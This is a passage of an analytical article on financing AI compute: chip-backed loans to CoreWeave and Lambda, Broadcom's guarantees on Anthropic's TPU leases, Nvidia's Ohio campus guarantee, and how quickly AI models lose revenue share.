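Companies borrow or sell shares to cover the gap. Amazon's long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $173.1 billion in nine months, 董 reports in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*, not counting an $8 billion arrangement to buy Nvidia chips through a separate company. Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Besides AI data centres, a European fine and a build-up of TPU systems for sale reduced Alphabet's cash flow.

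Negative cash flow is normal for a company that pays now for equipment it will use for years. CNR reports that the rating agency S&P expects six large buyers, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Most chips bought in 2026 will still be earning money in 2029 if they last six years, but their owners will have to replace them that year if they last three.

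Companies have also promised to keep buying. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, mostly for computing infrastructure, inventory and energy. It could not easily cancel them if demand fell.

### Why a long chip life can hurt chip makers

Owners gain when chips last longer, but chip makers may sell fewer of them. For a $500 billion fleet that has stopped growing, yearly sales are $167 billion if chips last three years and $83 billion if they last six. The difference is much smaller when purchases are growing fast. If they have been growing by 50% a year when the fleet reaches $500 billion, sales that year are $237 billion with a three-year life, only 30% more than the $183 billion with a six-year life.

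Nvidia benefits from both durable chips and frequent replacement. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes a campus in Ohio where each generation of chips could bring the company $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, with several upgrades over 20 years. That averages $25 billion to $33 billion a year if the tenant replaces the chips every six years, or twice that if it replaces them every three. The article also describes Nvidia's chips as durable and therefore "rentable and financeable". Buyers can borrow more against a chip that will keep its value, so a reputation for durability helps Nvidia sell the first generation even if it delays sales of the second.

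Old chips also compete with new ones, as used IBM 360s did with the 370. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, joked that once Blackwell chips were shipping "you couldn't give Hoppers away", according to a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives reprinted. This was a good argument for buying Blackwell, but if demand for Hoppers did fall that far, lenders holding them as collateral could recover little by selling them.

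### Loans backed by customer contracts

Many chip owners borrow through a subsidiary that owns the chips and the contract with the customer who rents them. The lender commits a sum, the subsidiary draws it in stages as equipment arrives, and the customer's rent repays the debt. CoreWeave has taken out several of these loans. Their interest rates are set above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in US dollars.

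| CoreWeave loan | Customers | Length of loan | Length of contracts | Interest above SOFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.6 billion, July 2025 | OpenAI | 5 years | At least as long as the loan | 4.0 points |
| $3.1 billion, May 2026 | Two, below investment grade | About 5.5 years | At least as long as the loan | 4.5 points |
| $2.6 billion, August 2026 | A varied group | About 5 years | About 3 years on average | 5.5 points |

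The terms of the 2025 loan come from TechIntelPro's *CoreWeave Raises $2.6B to Boost AI Cloud for OpenAI* (2025). When a contract lasts as long as the loan, the lender mainly has to judge whether the customer will pay. Moody's rated the May loan Ba2, below investment grade. In October 2026 it gave an investment-grade rating, Baa1, to a $1.0 billion loan to CoreWeave's rival Lambda. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt*, explains that Lambda had two investment-grade customers. Both loans paid for similar hardware, so the customers' creditworthiness probably explains much of the difference in ratings.

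The August loan gave lenders a different risk, because the debt outlasts the average customer contract. When that contract ends after three years, about two years of debt remain, and CoreWeave must renew the contract or find another customer. Half the chips' cost is still on the books at that point, under CoreWeave's six-year depreciation schedule. CoreWeave (2026) presents the loan as evidence that lenders trust the long-term value of Nvidia's chips, but the lenders charged one percentage point more than in May, although the loan had the same ratings.

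*The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) treats that extra point as the market's price for the risk that customers will not renew. On a $100 loan repaid in five equal yearly installments, an extra point of interest adds $3 in total. After three years, the borrower still owes $40. If the $3 just covers the added risk, lenders expect to lose about 7.5% of that $40, as they would if they saw a 15% chance of losing half of it.

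This is a rough estimate from two loans. Credit conditions could have changed in the three months between them, and the varied customers behind the August loan should have made it safer in other ways. It is also not public which chips qualify as replacements or what happens if CoreWeave cannot find a new customer.

A lender's loss can depend as much on how quickly the borrower repays as on the value of the chips. Suppose a lender lends $30,000 on the $40,000 accelerator. If the borrower repays in five equal yearly amounts, it owes $12,000 after three years. If it repays only half during the five years and the rest at the end, it still owes $21,000 at that point. The next table shows how much the lender would be short if it had to sell the chip then.

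| Yearly fall in market value | Sale price after three years | Shortfall on $12,000 | Shortfall on $21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | $22,100 | none | none |
| 29% | $14,300 | none | $6,700 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $7,000 | $16,000 |

The slower loan resembles those on IBM's 3380 disk drives, which also left a large final payment that depended on resale value. Even the faster loan leaves the lender little margin if the chips lose 29% of their value a year. If a forced sale brought 20% less than the market price, the lender would recover about $11,500 of the $12,000 it was owed.

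When rents fall, a customer with a fixed contract loses first. A customer that agreed to pay $2.35 an hour when the market rent is $1.70 overpays by about $5,700 a year for each chip. The chip's owner is protected until the contract ends or the customer defaults, and then has to accept the lower rent. If that no longer covers the debt, the lender may have to take the chips. An AI company is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, which is also when the chips would be hardest to rent or sell.

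A lender that takes the chips may have to run them. In June 2025 the AI company xAI raised $5 billion of debt that gave lenders the right to take over Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, and rent it out until they recovered their money. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, argues that a cluster's value depends on how well it is running and whether the staff who know it stay. Her figure of 9% of GPUs failing each year comes from Meta's training interruptions, which are poor evidence of permanent failures. But a lender would need staff to run even reliable chips, and those staff might leave in a default.

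### Guarantees from chip makers

Some chip makers now take on part of the lenders' risk. In June 2026, investors led by the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone agreed to lend $34.5 billion for Google TPUs that Anthropic would lease for five years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the arrangement, in which a company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, guarantees most of the lenders against a shortfall.

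| Class of debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| Senior, A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior, B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The sale proceeds go to the senior lenders first, and the junior lenders receive only what is left. If the proceeds don't fully repay the senior lenders, Broadcom covers the shortfall, up to $29 billion. The junior lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, partly because they have no guarantee and partly because they are paid later. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth to the A2 lenders.

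Suppose the racks cost $35 billion and all arrived at the start, and that Anthropic defaults after two years, having repaid two-fifths of each class of debt. It still owes the senior lenders $18 billion and the junior lenders $2.7 billion. The table leaves out interest.

| Yearly fall in the racks' value | Sale proceeds | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | $23.5 billion | nothing | nothing |
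| 29% | $17.6 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 50% | $8.75 billion | $9.25 billion | $2.7 billion |

The senior lenders lose nothing in any of these cases, as long as Broadcom can pay. Broadcom's exposure shrinks over time, because Anthropic's payments are scheduled to repay the notes in full over five years, as 张 explains in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单*.

Broadcom's guarantee is narrower than those that hurt Lloyd's and Atlantic, which had to pay when customers left for better machines. Anthropic has committed to five years, so a better chip alone does not trigger Broadcom's guarantee. Broadcom also has some influence over when new TPUs appear, whereas the Lloyd's underwriters had none over IBM. But Broadcom has no influence over Nvidia, whose future chips could reduce the value of the TPUs Broadcom has guaranteed.

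More concerning, Broadcom has repeated the bet with the same customer. In October 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranged $63 billion to buy more Broadcom chips and network equipment for Anthropic. About $43.5 billion of it is senior debt, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Broadcom's guarantee is as large as the senior debt, 杨 reports in *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底*.

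The two guarantees total about $72.5 billion. Broadcom is unlikely to owe that much at once, since the first guarantee should shrink while the new chips arrive from 2027. Still, one default could trigger both, much as a single IBM announcement could trigger claims on every policy covering the same machine. In May Broadcom had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash. S&P considered the first guarantee slightly negative for Broadcom's credit, and Moody's warned that several such deals in a short period would increase the risk.

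Epoch AI argues that, because of deals like these, a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit AI computing in the near term. It points out that investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, and that by May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, about five times its level five months earlier. But that $4.5 billion was only 13% of the debt. Lenders have been much more willing to rely on Broadcom than on the resale value of TPUs.

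In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee a building project, the Ohio campus, rather than chips. The developer SB Energy will own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains that Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price, then to sell the site. Nvidia covers any remaining shortfall, up to $105 billion. Nvidia's own summary describes slightly broader coverage, which includes parts of the lease and power payments as well as the site's residual value.

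OpenAI has agreed to repay anything Nvidia pays out under the guarantee, but that promise may be worth little if OpenAI is insolvent. The guarantee is not yet fully in force, and Nvidia expects it to take effect in stages between 2028 and 2030. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the guarantee depends on financing, land, power and chip purchases being under way.

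Nvidia is better off guaranteeing buildings than chips. A new Nvidia chip would lower the value of old chips, but a site that can power and cool the new chip could keep its value. In return for its guarantee, Nvidia becomes the only chip supplier for the part of the campus it covers.

### How fast AI models lose value

Many companies that own or lease accelerators use them to train AI models, which are also assets. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how fast models lose revenue to newer ones. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI models. The quality of a model's answers stays the same for as long as it is on sale, so any loss of market share must come from outside the model.

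A leading AI model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in the first year. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. Companies typically kept a model in service for 16 months, by which time it had about 1% of its peak share. By this measure, AI models depreciate about ten times as fast as the servers that run them.

The 96% is a fall in market share, so it overstates the fall in dollars. OpenRouter grew so quickly that a typical leading model still on sale after a year earned about as much as it had at first. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest AI companies' revenue, the model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. The decline also varied by use. A leading model's share halved in about nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation. Companies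 with long contracts probably switch models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

Even so, a model has little time to earn back its development cost. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a profit margin of 60%, its annualised revenue four weeks after launch must be 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost. A model that cost $1 billion to develop would need annualised revenue of $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion by then.

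Some of the development spending loses value more slowly, because it produces data, methods and infrastructure that a company can use in its next models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a company's lead in capability shrinks by roughly 40% to 50% a year, much more slowly than the share of any one model.

Suppose a company spends $40 billion on chips and $10 billion on developing models. If the chips lose 18% of their value in the first year, the company loses $7.2 billion on them. If all the development money went into models that lose 96% of their value in that year, it loses $9.6 billion on the models, even though they cost a quarter as much as the chips. If half the development money built capability that carries over to later models, the loss on development is about $7 billion. AI companies do not publish this split, so investors cannot tell which figure is closer to the actual loss.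 If the company spread the cost of the models evenly over six years, as it does for the chips, it would record only $1.7 billion of that cost in the first year.

When an old model loses its customers, the company can run a newer one on the same chips, so the chips do not become worthless. But the company has to keep spending on new models to earn enough from the chips. Anthropic's five-year lease lasts nearly four typical model lifetimes, so Anthropic will have to earn most of the rent from models that did not exist when the lenders agreed to the deal.

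When customers move from one AI company to another, demand for chips can stay the same, because the company that gains them needs chips too. A cloud company that rents chips to several AI companies can therefore replace business lost from one with business from another. A lender that depends on a single AI company can't offset a loss this way.
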